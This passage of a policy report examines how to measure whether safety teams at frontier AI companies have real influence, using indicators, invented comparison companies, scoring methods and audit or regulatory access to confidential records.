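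A company can have a good policy and a poor record. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored 4.7 out of 10, not far below the top score of 5.7, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Google scored 5.6 although its policy is not public, because the institute also gave credit for what companies told it in the survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify these claims.

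A separate part of the index compares who makes decisions under each company's safety framework. Under Meta's April 2026 framework, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk can approve a model. xAI's August 2025 framework doesn't name a decision-maker. Reviewers also criticised OpenAI for letting executives override its Safety Advisory Group.

The table shows how far these sources reach the six kinds of indicator.

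| Indicator | AI Safety Index | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Asked about, but only one company gave a number | Not required | Suitable staffing, with no published figure |
| Make-up | Not covered | Not required | No demographic figures |
| Resources | What frameworks promise, and how long outside testers had | Not required | Suitable money, computing power and information |
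| Decision rights | Who advises, decides and oversees | How assessments enter into launch decisions | Defined responsibilities |
| Follow-through | No figures | No figures | No figures |
| Treatment of dissent | Policies and known cases | California protects some staff who report dangers | Internal challenge without retaliation |

The empty row is the most important one. Outsiders can now learn a good deal about who has the authority to make which decisions at some frontier AI companies, but not how often those companies act on their safety teams' advice.

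### Twelve indicators and how to game them

An investigator could use the following table as a list of what to request. A good value usually rules out one weakness but does not prove that the team has influence.

| Indicator | Definition | Source | What a good value rules out | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review capacity | Thorough reviews the staff have time for ÷ launches | Staff and launch records | A team too small for its stated job | Make the reviews superficial |
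| Make-up of approvers | Each group's share of launch approvers, compared with its share of the team | Staff records | Variety only among people without a say | Appoint approvers who do as they are told |
| Requests granted | Amount supplied ÷ amount requested | Budget records | A team denied most of what it asks for | Press the team to ask for less |
| Computing power | Team's use ÷ all research use | Chip logs | A promise of chips that never arrive | Count product filters as safety research |
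| Testing time | Days from final model to launch | Outside testers | Too little time to finish the tests | Count from an early version |
| Reach of the veto | Launches the team can refuse ÷ all launches | Release procedure | A veto over almost nothing | Combine many small launches into one |
| Job security | Who sets the head of safety's pay and can dismiss her | Contract, committee rules | A head whom the product chief can remove | Abolish the post in a reorganisation |
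| Serious advice adopted | Share carried out and checked | Recommendation log | Routine rejection of serious advice | Discourage difficult requests |
| Recorded overrules | Share of overrules with signed reasons | Decision log | Overrules that nobody has to explain | Settle disputes by phone |
| Changes due to the team | Changes that nobody else required or had planned | Design histories | A team that only endorses others' decisions | Credit the team for planned changes |
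| Relative turnover | Team's departure rate ÷ rate for similar staff | Personnel records | An unusual exodus | Pay unhappy staff to stay |
| Trust in reporting | Serious concerns reported ÷ concerns staff admit to in an anonymous survey | Independent survey | A reporting channel that few people trust | Let managers run the survey |

Evidence that an ethics or safety team has influence deserves more weight when it is harder to fake. A company can count product filters as safety research just by changing a label in a spreadsheet. But giving outside directors the right to block a launch takes real control away from executives, so they are unlikely to do it just for show.

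A company's figures are harder to falsify if someone outside the company also has a record. For example, outside testers know when they received the final version of a model. Comparing two of the company's own figures can also reveal manipulation, as when the share of serious recommendations adopted rises while the number of serious recommendations falls.

Outsiders can create bad incentives. Suppose one company publishes four cases in which it overruled its ethics or safety team, with reasons, and another keeps no record. If journalists criticise only the first, other companies will learn to keep no records. A record that includes some embarrassing decisions should therefore count more in a company's favour than no record.

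### Two invented companies

Suppose companies A and B each have 1,000 employees and launch 600 products and updates a year. Each safety team made 12 serious recommendations last year.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 60 (6%) | 20 (2%) |
| Women on the team | 50% | 25% |
| Power over launches | Advice only | Approval required, unless the chief executive overrules the team |
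| Record of overrules | None | Four, all with signed reasons |
| Serious recommendations adopted | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

B adopted eight serious recommendations and A adopted one, although A has three times as many safety staff and would come first in a newspaper's ranking by headcount. This difference is unlikely to be due to luck. If the companies were equally willing to act and adopted nine of the 24 recommendations between them, the chance that A would account for at most one is about 1 in 200.

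B's lead could still be misleading. Its team may have asked for easier changes, so an independent reviewer should grade both sets of recommendations for severity. B might also have made some of the changes without its team. But even if A's single change was entirely due to its team, B's team made more difference unless B would have made at least seven of its eight changes anyway. A's product staff might also be dropping dangerous features before review. Without evidence of that, B's team looks much more influential.

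The headcount does show that B's safety team is too small. At 23 thorough reviews per person a year, the team can complete 460, so at least 140 launches go ahead without a thorough review. B should hire more safety staff. A's team has time to review every launch, so A mainly needs to give its existing staff more say.

### One score or a profile?

A rating organisation might combine these facts into a single score, for example by marking each company out of 10 on four indicators and taking the average.

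| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 | 3 |
| Make-up | 10 | 4 |
| Decision rights | 2 | 8 |
| Follow-through | 1 | 7 |
| Average | 5.75 | 5.5 |

A wins, although it ignored 11 of its team's 12 serious recommendations. If follow-through counts double, B wins by 5.8 to 4.8.

The main problem with an average is that it lets a large staff make up for having no say, and changing the weights doesn't solve this. A team has to review a product, find the fault and then get the company to act. Suppose each company's products contain 100 serious faults, and the companies respond to every finding as they did to the 12 recommendations.

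| | Faults in reviewed products | Faults found | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 7 |
| B | 77 | 54 | 36 |
| A, with enough extra staff to find every fault | 100 | 100 | 8 |
| A, if it acted on advice as often as B | 100 | 80 | 53 |

Extra staff would lead A to repair one more fault, compared with 46 more if it took its team's advice as often as B does. The last row also shows that staff numbers matter a great deal once a company takes its team's advice, because A would then do better than B.

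A single score could be useful because few people will study a table of twelve indicators, and companies may compete harder over a grade that everyone can understand. If nobody offers a better ranking, journalists will probably keep using headcount. The Future of Life Institute averages its grades in six areas into an overall grade, so governance counts for only a sixth of it. Anthropic's overall C+ hides the gap between its B+ for sharing information and its D+ for preparations against existential risk. But the institute also publishes the separate grades, so readers can see how each company did in each area.

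A profile is better for judging influence, and a rating organisation can make it easier to use by adding minimum conditions. For example, it could refuse a favourable verdict to any company where nobody has to answer the safety team's objections, or which won't disclose what happened to serious recommendations, however many people the company hired. The organisation could then choose between three verdicts: good evidence of influence, good evidence of little influence, and too little information. Most frontier AI companies would probably be rated "too little information" today, because they don't publish what happened to their teams' recommendations.

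### Who could check confidential records?

A company doesn't have to publish its most sensitive records for the public to learn something from them.

| Confidential record | Who could check it | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Overrules and the reasons for them | Auditor | How many there were, and how many concerned severe harms |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Regulator | Whether the company followed its own safety rules |
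| Drafts of the team's advice | Auditor | How often serious objections became weaker before submission |
| Dismissals of safety staff | Committee of outside directors | Whether people who broke the same rule received the same penalty |

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor will check whether the company complies with the state's new law and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Auditors must get access to all the materials they need (DLA Piper, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as part of a shift from making companies describe their procedures to making them show that the procedures work.

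Auditors will mostly test companies against promises the companies wrote themselves, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out. If a framework promises only that executives will consider the safety team's advice, an auditor can confirm that they held a meeting. If it promises that anyone who overrules the team will sign a statement of reasons within a week, the auditor can count the statements and check whether any are missing. Outsiders who want useful audits should therefore press companies to promise specific actions that leave records an auditor can count.

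The company chooses and pays its auditor, who may worry about losing the contract after a harsh report. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license and oversee these auditing organisations. Licensing could help if the government withdrew licences from auditors who overlooked obvious problems.

Regulators don't depend on the company for their fees in the same way, and they can require every company to use the same definitions. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose AI from 2 August 2026, including by requesting information and access to models. The Commission could ask every company how many launches went ahead against the safety team's advice, then publish the total without naming anyone. New York's new office will receive confidential summaries of the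 risks from companies' internal use of their models, normally every three months. From 2028 it will also publish a yearly report with anonymous information about safety incidents. Neither the summaries nor the report must include figures on overruled advice.

Directors have the best access, because they can ask for personnel files and internal messages that a regulator may never know about. Under the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report themselves if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors already pose most of the danger. But directors usually see only what executives choose to send them, and they may want the launch as much as the executives do. Their assurances would be more convincing if an auditor chose the cases they examine.
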